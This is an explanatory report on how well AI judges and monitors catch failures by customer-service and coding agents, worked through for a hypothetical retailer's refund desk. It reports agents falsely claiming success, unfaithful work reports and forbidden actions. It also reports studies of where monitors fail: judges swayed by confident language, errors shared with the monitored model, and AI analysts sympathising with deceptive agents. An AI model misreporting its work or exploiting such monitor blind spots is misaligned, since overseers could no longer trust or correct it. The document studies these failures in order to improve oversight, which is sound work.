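A false report of success is especially hard to catch, because the customer has no reason to complain until a promised refund fails to arrive. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani tested whether AI judges could detect such reports. The main data were 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. In 1,730 runs, the database ended in the wrong state. Advani sorted these failures by the agent's last message, using fixed text patterns such as "has been processed" and "I'm unable to". The agent claimed success in 616 of them. In another 753, it admitted failure, asked to proceed or handed the customer to a person. The rest were unclear.

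False successes made up 45% of the airline's failures and 47% of the shop's, but only 3% of the telecom company's, where the simulated customer could also check the result. The patterns don't test whether the action described in the message took place, so some of the 616 cases may be real refunds that the agent should not have given, like the one for the kettle.

On a sample of 200 failures, a human reviewer agreed with the text patterns 91.5% of the time and with GPT-5 83.5% of the time. The comparison favours the patterns because the sample left out messages they had labelled unclear, but recognising a few stock phrases doesn't require a model.

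Advani then asked five judges whether the agent had completed the task: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The sample mixed false successes with real ones in roughly equal numbers. The judges worked under five conditions:

- They read the whole conversation.
- They read it without the agent's last message.
- They had a checklist of completion criteria.
- They saw only the customer's requests and the tool records.
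- They went through the conversation turn by turn.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the last message had the best AUROC, 0.64. When given the full task specification, including the expected actions, it scored 0.63.

A much simpler detector reached 0.83 on tasks not in its training data. It counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to those that appear in few conversations, and learns which combinations are associated with false success. It takes about a millisecond per conversation, compared with about four seconds for a judge. When each method flagged the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious, the detector caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%.

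The paper also reports precision of 50% for the detector and 58% for the judge, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the two were tested on sets with different shares of false successes. The reported recall and precision imply that about 7% of the detector's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. With a 7% share, the judge would have caught roughly 16% of false successes, and only about 11% of its flags would have been right. Flagging the same number of runs at random would have caught about 10% of false successes, with about 7% of flags right.

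Advani attributes the judges' poor results to confident closing language. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how likely a run was to be complete, three judges rated failed runs that ended with a claim of success 0.27 to 0.36 higher than failed runs that ended with an admission of failure. The judges apparently treated the agent's word as evidence. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because removing the last message improved the best judge's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64 and made one judge slightly worse.

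The study repeats the comparison on 1,879 failed runs of AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents operate email, payment and shopping apps. The agents had reported success in 1,425 of them. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.54, while a detector that counted the agents' software calls had 0.95. This gap is much less informative than it looks. Advani asked the judges whether each task was complete, and the right answer was always "no". But the AUROC measured whether they rated false successes as more likely to have failed than admitted failures, so a judge that correctly answered "no" every time, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5. The detector had been trained to distinguish false successes from admitted failures.

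The winning detectors are learned models, and their training labels depended on the state of each system. A company that can compare every claim with its database needs a detector less, though one may help where that comparison is slow or covers only some systems. The detectors don't transfer well between businesses. When Advani trained a detector on either the airline or the shop and tested it on the other, the average AUROC was about 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business raised it to 0.83. The judges had no training examples from either business, so the result mainly shows how much labelled examples of one specific failure can help.

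### Results with newer judges

The newest judge in Advani's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and today's strongest models are considerably better. Im tested older and newer judges on the airline and shop tasks from the same benchmark. GPT-4.1 mini, a small judge, graded 2,160 runs twice and gave the same verdict on 98% of them, but it passed 92% of the runs that had ended in the wrong state.

Two people who had not seen any automated verdicts then labelled 120 runs. In 11 of them, the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. The judges read the complete transcripts of these runs, with or without the airline's or shop's policy:

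| Method | Forbidden changes caught, of 11 | Correct runs wrongly failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 11 | 40 |
| Fixed rule | 11 | 2 |

The fixed rule fails a run if the agent changed the data when the task didn't call for it, or didn't change the data when the task did. To apply it, someone must know in advance whether a change is due, which is what the retailer wants to find out in a refund conversation. The rule also misses changes that were due but had the wrong content. The newer judge was better than the older one at spotting forbidden changes, but it failed nearly everything when given the policy, which a refund judge needs. The retailer therefore has to test any new evidence on good conversations as well as bad ones. The exact rates are uncertain because there were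 only 11 forbidden changes. The two labellers also often disagreed about whether an agent had followed the policy, with a kappa of 0.31 even after discussing the criteria.

In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a similar improvement between model generations. They planted violations of company guidelines in simulated service conversations for three industries. GPT-4o caught 51% to 57% of the replies that broke a rule, depending on the industry, and GPT-5 caught 78% to 84%. GPT-5 still labelled every reply correctly in only 28% to 47% of conversations. The planted violations were unusually hard to catch, because the researchers kept only those that another AI judge had missed.

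The most encouraging result comes from a study of coding agents' reports on their own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) sampled 435 reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. GPT-6 Astra was then given the reports and the records of the work. When asked simply "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?", it caught 60% of the false or unsupported claims, and 79% of its flags were right. When told to check each claim against a list of known error types, it caught 87%, and 91% of its flags were right.

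The list may not account for all of the improvement, because the second version also had to give a verdict on each claim. One author labelled the claims and another verified those labels, so the first author's labels may have anchored the second's judgement. Even so, recall this high shows that AI judges' poor detection of false success can be improved. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that its judge could generally tell when an agent's tool calls didn't support a claim of success, but gives no detection rate.

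### Planting known faults

Some defects are so rare that a random sample may contain none. The retailer can instead copy a correct conversation, insert one fault and run the judge on both versions. Mohammadi shows why the original matters. One judge read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and appeared to catch 34% to 76% of four types of fault. But these faults had left the reply unchanged, so the judge was reading exactly the same text as in the correct version, and it flagged the originals just as often. The useful measure is the difference:

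paired discrimination = share of faulty versions flagged − share of their originals flagged

For that judge it was zero. When the same model read the whole record with instructions to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order". The judge caught one of these promises all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. A test that used only one promise could have shown either perfect recall or almost none.

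In *CARGO*, Chhabra, Patel and Medrano (2026) found an equally sharp contrast with a judge built for Dell's technical support assistant. Run on two different models, the judge caught 50 and 49 of 50 answers that contradicted a known fact, but only 20% of answers with a faulty procedure, such as a missing step or the wrong policy. An explicit instruction about procedures didn't close the gap.

Planted faults can be easier to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early. When a real model ran the refund desk, the same kind of judge caught only 6 of 13 such failures. The seven it missed ended with replies that sounded as if the problem had been resolved. Planting faults works well for testing known types of defect, but the retailer still needs blind review to find types it hasn't thought of.

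### Defect types to test

This checklist adapts errors from work on coding agents by Zhang and colleagues, Mohammadi, and Yang and colleagues, and one from *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks. It starts with errors that may be visible in a single reply and ends with those that depend on the whole conversation.

| Defect | Example for the retailer | What the judge has to compare |
|---|---|---|
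| Wrong language or tone | An English-speaking customer gets a reply in Vietnamese | The reply and the customer's last message |
| Invented fact or promise | "I've also cancelled your subscription", when there is none | The reply and the records |
| Wrong amount | The agent quotes $54 for a $45 refund | The reply and the order |
| Action without the intended effect | The agent turns off marketing emails by saving the word "False", which the software treats as "on" | The reply and the final setting |
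| Partial completion | The customer returns two items and the agent refunds one, then says everything is done | The request and all the resulting actions |
| Right action, wrong target | The agent changes the address on last month's order | The request and the order number |
| Skipped step | The agent refunds an eligible item without checking eligibility | The procedure and the tool calls |
| Missing or ignored confirmation | The agent places an order before the customer agrees, or refuses to place it afterwards | The proposal, the customer's answer and the action |
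| Changed cart | An item appears that the customer never requested | The cart before and after each turn |
| Forgotten constraint | The customer mentions a latex allergy, and the agent later sends latex gloves | An early message and a late action |
| Lost reference | After two unrelated questions, "confirm my order" leads to the wrong order | The latest message and a proposal several turns earlier |
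| Stuck handover | The customer asks for a person, then says "never mind", and the agent still won't help | The whole conversation |

Zhang and colleagues report that their judge did worse when recognising a defect required more of the conversation, but they describe its performance on each type in words such as "medium" and "very low" instead of giving measured rates. The invented promises in Mohammadi's test are an exception, since each was a single sentence in the final reply. The retailer should therefore test every row, with several wordings and a correct version of each conversation. In the correct version for the confirmation row, the customer would clearly agree before the agent places the order.

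## Testing whether the judge shares the monitored model's errors

Suppose the retailer's refund judge misses 10% of bad refunds, and a vendor offers a second judge that also misses 10%. If the retailer reviews every conversation that either judge flags, a bad refund gets through only when both judges miss it. If their misses are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of bad refunds get through. But two judges often make *correlated errors*, meaning they are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the share of bad refunds that get through rises to 5.5%.

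For two judges that each miss a share p of failures, with a correlation of ρ between their misses, the formula is:

share missed by both = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The p² term is the probability that two judges would both miss an error if their misses were independent, and the rest is the added probability from the correlation between their misses. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the total is 0.01 + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.055.

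| Correlation | Failures missed by both | Share of the first judge's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 23% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

The judge can also share errors with the agent it monitors. The retailer's agent refunded the kettle because it overlooked an exception at the end of a sentence, and a judge built on the same model may overlook it too. Testing that judge on other agents' failures would then overstate how many of this agent's failures it catches.

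### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks among three wrong options. On a leaderboard of 349 models run by the AI company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models were more likely to make the same errors if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models were also more likely to make the same errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those factors.

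Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter one. For each pair of models, it uses the other models' answers to estimate how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong option was. Among 18 models from six families, the paper still found more shared failures than these factors could explain. Judges that shared more failures with a model also tended to accept more of its wrong answers, with a correlation of about 0.5.

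Kim and colleagues show how shared errors distort grading. They took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers as the answer key for all the others. Each of these judges overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions where it had erred. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against ground truth. The retailer's judge can read the policy and the order record, so it relies less on its own knowledge than these judges did, but it can still misread a policy in the same way as the agent.

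*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of model similarity that adjusts for accuracy. It is calculated like Cohen's kappa, except that the expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. Independent models would both be right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on another 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If the two models actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.31. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a narrow choice counts differently from a confident one.

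Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, however, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

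They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't explain most of the trend. If it continued, AI judges would become less useful as independent checks while people came to depend on them more.

### Whether newer models still err alike

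Those 130 models are now at least nearly two years old, but newer models' errors are still correlated. Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) graded 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions that software could mark. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. Chen also tested 67 models on mathematics, and all of them failed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so they can understate how often a whole panel fails at once. Mistakes in the answer key might account for some of the 17.

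Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. With an average error correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about two independent judges:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

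Adding more similar judges can't raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, versus 71.8% for its best member, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings. Majority voting also differs from the retailer's plan to review anything that either judge flags. Under that plan, a second judge can't lower recall, though it adds false flags.

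People seem to err more independently than AI models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found contrary evidence when it scored models on 62 tasks. The weaker models had very similar patterns of deviation, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the two best, from Anthropic and Google, had a correlation of only 0.12. This suggests that strong models can differ a great deal, though it is based on a single pair and a small set of tasks.

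Buying the second judge from another company may help less than expected. In Chen's results, errors were only slightly more correlated within a company's models than across companies (0.53 versus 0.46 on the mix, 0.40 versus 0.38 on the harder benchmark). Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using probes to read each verdict from the model's activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models matters far more than whether they come from the same family.

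The formula shows why lowering the correlation only slightly reduces the share of failures that both judges miss. If each judge misses 20% of failures, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces that share from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each judge's miss rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

The 2026 studies show that errors still overlap, but none repeats the comparison by Goel and colleagues on current models, so it isn't clear whether similarity is still rising with capability. Even if it is, better judges may leave fewer failures undetected. Two judges that each miss 20% of failures, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, jointly miss 8.8%. Two stronger judges that each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.6, jointly miss 3.1%. The second judge adds less in the stronger pair, though, because it catches 38% of the first one's misses instead of 56%.

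### Different designs and better auditors

A judge with a different design might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Both are *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The comparison used essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already graded.

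Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of seven sets of texts and checked how three LLM judges had graded the same 84 items. Of the 252 LLM verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the judges' errors had been independent of Jev's, about 50% would have done so, even allowing for each judge's general tendency to grade too harshly or too generously. For the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of the LLM verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with 48% expected from independent errors.

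Twelve errors per set is a small sample. In the sets with several human graders, the graders disagreed among themselves on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so some of Jev's verdicts in those cases may be defensible. The Decider's makers appear to have trained it partly on examples labelled by an OpenAI model closely related to one of the three LLM judges. Products with different designs and sellers can therefore learn from the same source.

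These shared errors weaken the common setup in which a cheap judge decides the cases it can classify with high confidence and passes the rest to a more expensive judge. The expensive judge never receives the confident errors, and would have repeated most of Jev's anyway. With the three LLM judges as backup, such combinations beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the thresholds using the test data. However, the combinations often cut the cost by more than half.

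A model that rarely makes a certain mistake can also be bad at correcting it in others. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, gave Qwen2.5-72B questions that contained a misleading hint, such as a claim that most people had chosen option B. A second model then read Qwen's reasoning and answer and gave the final verdict. These are the shares of correct answers for two kinds of hint:

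| Model | Popular opinion, alone | Popular opinion, auditing Qwen | Expert opinion, alone | Expert opinion, auditing Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.0% | – | 66.5% | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 40.0% | 82.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 82.8% |

Kimi resisted the hints best when it worked alone, but it was the worst of the five auditors on both hints. Sharing Qwen's errors can't explain this. Qwen's answers to the popular-opinion questions were right 83% of the time, and the final score after Kimi's audit was 40%, so Kimi must have replaced many right answers with wrong ones.

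Each figure averages four datasets of 50 questions, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. With 200 questions, the margin of error is up to about seven points either way. Kimi's drop is far too large to be chance, but GPT-4o's improvement over Qwen on the popular-opinion questions could be. When the hint was the user's own opinion, GPT-4o as auditor scored 64.0%, no better than Qwen alone at 65.5%, while GLM-5 raised the score to 89.0%. Wang and colleagues audited only Qwen, so the auditors may rank differently on other models. The retailer should test a second judge on the exact job it will do, showing it the first judge's reasoning only if it will see that reasoning in production.

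### Self-preference

Judges sometimes give high marks to work by their own model, for three possible reasons. The work may deserve it. The judge may share the model's error, in which case it would accept the same mistake from anyone. Or the judge may show *self-preference*, which *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines as favouring its own bad answers more often than equally bad answers from another model.

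*PRIMEAPE* separates these by comparing the judge's preferences with those of people and of unrelated judges. Suppose people prefer a model's answers in 50% of pairs, and the same model acting as judge prefers them in 62%. If the human labels are right, the quality of the answers can't explain the excess of 12 percentage points. If unrelated judges prefer those answers in 57% of pairs, seven of the 12 points come from tastes or errors that judges share, and the other five are specific to that judge.

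Human labels are important here because other models may share the judge's mistakes. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead measures self-preference against the verdicts of three other models. If the judge and those models all accept a wrong answer, its high mark will look deserved.

Kim and colleagues show that a judge can favour models from its own company without self-preference. Their judges only supplied an answer key and never read the other models' work, so they could not have recognised its style. The judges overrated models from their own company because those models had chosen the same wrong options as the judges. Using a judge from another company should remove self-preference but may leave much of the shared error.

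The retailer can run a similar test on its refund judge. It needs, say, 100 failures by its own agent and 100 of the same types by an agent that runs on another company's model. Suppose the judge catches 60 of the first set and 80 of the second. The first set might just be harder to spot, so the retailer also runs an unrelated judge on both sets. If that judge catches 78 and 80, the refund judge is unusually bad at catching failures by the retailer's agent. To help find out why, the retailer can have another model reword the failures the refund judge missed, without changing the facts. If the refund judge still misses them, it probably shares the agent's error. If it now catches them, it was probably responding to the style.

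### AI analysts reading AI transcripts

Some collections of transcripts are too large for people to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three people spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security incident involving the company's agents. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and left most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the API credits for this, which came to about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript.

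In its section on limitations, METR says that these analysts often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One failed to say clearly that an action it described was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the same action, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the action.

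About 5% of the investigated agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the rest ran on an OpenAI research model. Similar training might explain the analysts' sympathy, but nobody tested that. A long transcript written from one agent's point of view might also sway an unrelated model, much as confident closing messages swayed the judges in Advani's study of false success.

The analysts also made more ordinary mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators tried to check the work by hand, but the analysts produced well over 1,000 pages, much of it hard to follow, so the investigators often had to trust the analysts' claims without checking them. METR believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also says a similar investigation without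 AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available.

*Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) treats the case as a failed real-world test of using AI to counter AI. The evidence is weaker than that, because the investigators didn't measure how often their analysts were wrong or compare them with analysts built on another company's model. It does show that asking a second AI agent is a poor way to settle a doubtful case when nobody has tested whether the two agents make the same mistakes.

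### Counting joint misses before buying a second judge

Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. The retailer could ask its judges in separate runs whether the policy allows a refund and whether it excludes one. The check misses errors where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and the check could prove only 2% to 11%.

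A better test uses labelled failures:

1. Collect bad refunds by the retailer's own agent that people found through blind review or customer complaints, not through the first judge's flags.
2. Run both judges on every case, without showing either one the other's verdict.
3. Count the failures that both judges catch, that only one catches and that neither catches.
4. Run both on a sample of good conversations to see how many false flags the second judge adds.

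With 100 bad refunds, the result might be:

| | Second judge catches it | Second judge misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge catches it | 71 | 9 | 80 |
| First judge misses it | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Both judges miss 11 of these refunds, compared with about four if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is (0.11 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.44. The second judge catches nine of the 20 refunds that the first one misses, or 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 68%. With ten or 20 labelled failures, the estimate of this rate would be very imprecise, because the first judge would have missed only a few of them.

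The retailer has about 80 bad refunds a day, so the second judge would find roughly seven more. If it also wrongly flags 1% of good refund conversations, it adds at most 99 false flags a day. An analyst would need about three and a half hours to read all the new flags, and would find about one bad refund by reading refund conversations at random for that long. The second judge may be worth its price despite the correlation. But the pair still misses 11% of bad refunds, so a single judge that misses 10% would be a better purchase if it costs no more than the pair and raises no more false flags.

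Before buying either, the analysts should read the 11 refunds that both judges missed. Both judges may have lacked the same evidence or used the same flawed rubric, and switching to a judge from another company would fix neither problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when all the judges used the same prompt. Repeated runs of one judge were even more alike, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.97. If most of the 11 refunds depend on a policy clause that neither judge received, adding that clause to the first judge's prompt is cheaper than buying a second judge.

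## Handling false alarms when failures are rare

Adding a second judge also adds false flags, and the retailer's first judge already raises 999 a day, compared with 90 true ones. Even a good judge can have this problem, because when only one conversation in 1,000 is a failure, a small error rate on the other 999 can produce more false flags than there are failures.

### The base-rate calculation

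Let p be the prevalence of failures, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. Out of N conversations, N × p are failures, and the judge flags a share s of them. The other N × (1 − p) are good, and the judge flags a share f of those. Precision is the true flags divided by all the flags, and N cancels out:

precision = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

For the retailer, that is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999) = 8.3%. Dividing the false flags by the true ones makes it easier to see where the problem lies:

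false flags per true flag = ((1 − p) / p) × (f / s)

The first factor is 999 for the retailer, and no improvement to the judge can change it. The second is 0.01 / 0.9, or 1/90, which gives 11.1 false flags for each true one. A judge that caught every failure would still raise ten. Lowering the false-positive rate helps far more, as these figures for a judge with 90% sensitivity show:

| False-positive rate | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision | Hours to read them all |
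|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 170 |
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 36 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 6 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 90% | 3 |

The retailer can also change p by choosing where to look. Its 10,000 refund conversations contain 80 of the 100 failures. If the judge's error rates are the same for refunds as for other conversations, it raises 72 true flags and 99 false ones in the refund conversations, for a precision of 42%. In the other 90,000 conversations it raises 18 true flags and 900 false ones, for a precision of 2%. Analysts who can't read every flag should start with the ones from refund conversations.

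### Why judges look better in tests

Published tests usually contain far more failures than live traffic does. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested AI models on spotting false references in scientific papers. More than half of the references in their main test sets were false, but they consider about 2% more realistic for papers submitted to a conference, though nobody knows the true figure well. They recalculated each checker's precision at that rate:

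| Checker | False references caught | Correct references flagged | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
| Lookup of the publication's identifier | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% |

With GPT-5.1, 24 out of 25 flags would be on correct references. Gemini misses more than half of the false references but still has the highest precision of the four, because precision depends on the ratio of the first column to the second. The simple lookup flags the fewest correct references, but it catches so few false ones that its precision is below Opus's. If 30% of references were false, the same Opus model would have a precision of 71.6%.

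The best results came from a rule-based checker that searched publication databases and sent Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the references it couldn't settle. Together they caught 99.0% of false references and flagged 3.7% of correct ones. If 2% of references were false, about 35% of those flagged would be false. Kim and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit because they developed the checker alongside the benchmark.

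A high AUROC doesn't prevent the problem either. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines detectors for agents that have started following an attacker's instructions. In eleven published evaluations of such detectors, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. Abbasi and colleagues trained one detector that had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, and only about 15 would be real, a precision of 7.6%. A second detector's AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.936, but its precision was three times as high, at 23.8%.

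A monitor's measured precision depends as much on which harmless cases are in the test as on the number of attacks. The first detector wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of a deliberately difficult group. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% with only ordinary harmless sessions and 3.9% with only difficult ones. A monitor running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 varied even more between two benchmarks. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on one and 31.3% on the other, which gives precisions of 32% and 5.4%.

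The retailer's false-positive rate is also an average of this kind. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of simple order questions and 5.5% of disputes, and disputes make up 10% of good conversations. The overall rate is (0.9 × 0.5%) + (0.1 × 5.5%) = 1%. If a postal strike doubles the share of disputes, the rate rises to 1.5%, and analysts get about 500 more false flags a day even though neither the agent nor the judge has changed.

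### How MagicSchool reduced its false alarms

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, a company that sells AI tools to schools, dealt with many false flags. Its products handle millions of messages a month from teachers and students. AI judges read samples of the output after the fact and send flags to analysts, who decide whether the product needs to change. A separate system handles urgent alerts, so nobody relies on these judges to protect a student in real time.

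Over six months, the judges had failed 140,000 of 2.5 million checks. When MagicSchool had a second AI judge re-examine those failures, it didn't confirm 94% of them. The second judge could have been wrong as well, but the disagreement was far too large for analysts to trust the queue. The company then made three changes to 21 judges, each of which looks for one type of failure:

- *Unanimous panels.* For 16 of the judges, the same model now applies the same rubric up to three, four or five times, and the case reaches the main queue only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process, so most cases still need only one run. Cases with split verdicts go into a separate record with lower priority.
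- *A model for each task.* Claude Sonnet 4.5 does most of the judging of tone, writing and teaching. GPT-5.4 does most of the checks that resemble a checklist, such as whether the mathematics is right. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, handles one task.
- *Softer rubrics.* Many rubrics now require the failure to be unambiguous, to dominate the response, or to show in the response as a whole instead of in one item on a list.

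The judge for excessive praise shows how much a rubric could change. The old version failed a response with three phrases of praise close together, even if it went on to correct the student's work in detail. The new version fails a response only if it contains at least five such phrases and the praise visibly crowds out the teaching.

MagicSchool tested each combination on two sets of artificial cases. One had 2,482 difficult requests with ordinary answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and showed how often the judges raised flags. The other had 570 severe failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge, and showed whether the judges still caught the worst cases. These are the results:

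| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the difficult requests | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that reviewers confirmed | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught, by judge | 73.3% to 100% | 100% for all 21 |

An analyst could read 88 flags in an afternoon and find more real failures than in the original 4,002. The number of confirmed failures rose partly because the team had also tightened the wording of nine rubrics for the failures it cared about most.

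### How far the result can be trusted

The perfect score on severe failures is weaker evidence than it looks. The smallest set had 12 cases, and catching all 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. For the largest set, with 79 cases, the lower bound is 95.4%. These bounds also assume that the cases are a fair sample of severe failures, but people at MagicSchool wrote or generated them to be obvious, and kept a case only if several AI judges also agreed that it was a failure. This filter would have removed severe failures that AI judges tend to miss.

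The team also chose the final settings based on results from the same two sets, so both scores would probably be worse on new cases. The precision figures were measured differently too, since reviewers read all 88 of the later flags but used fixed rules to dismiss many of the 4,002 earlier ones. This difference can't explain most of the improvement, because even if the rules had wrongly dismissed 100 real failures, the original precision would have been only 3%.

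What the judges found matters more to anyone copying the method. Of the 43 confirmed failures, 30 were responses that stopped abruptly or had a broken structure. Conventional software can catch many of these without a judge. The judges for everything else, including safety, accuracy and teaching, raised 58 flags between them, and reviewers confirmed 13, or 22%. (The paper contradicts itself on whether 20 flags for incomplete answers were real, but only the reading that they were false fits its total of 43.)

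Softening a rubric also changes what counts as a failure. The judge for shallow answers flagged 54.7% of the difficult requests before the change and 0.12% after it. Sonnet's answers were the same both times, so either the old judge nearly always misapplied its rubric, or MagicSchool decided that most shallow answers were not worth an analyst's time. The second is a reasonable business decision, but a dashboard showing the drop would falsely suggest that the answers had become deeper.

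A rubric that flags a response only when the failure dominates it would miss some failures. For example, the retailer's agent can promise a forbidden refund in one sentence of an otherwise excellent conversation. Requiring the judge to quote both the promise and the policy clause it violates reduces false flags without excluding such brief failures.

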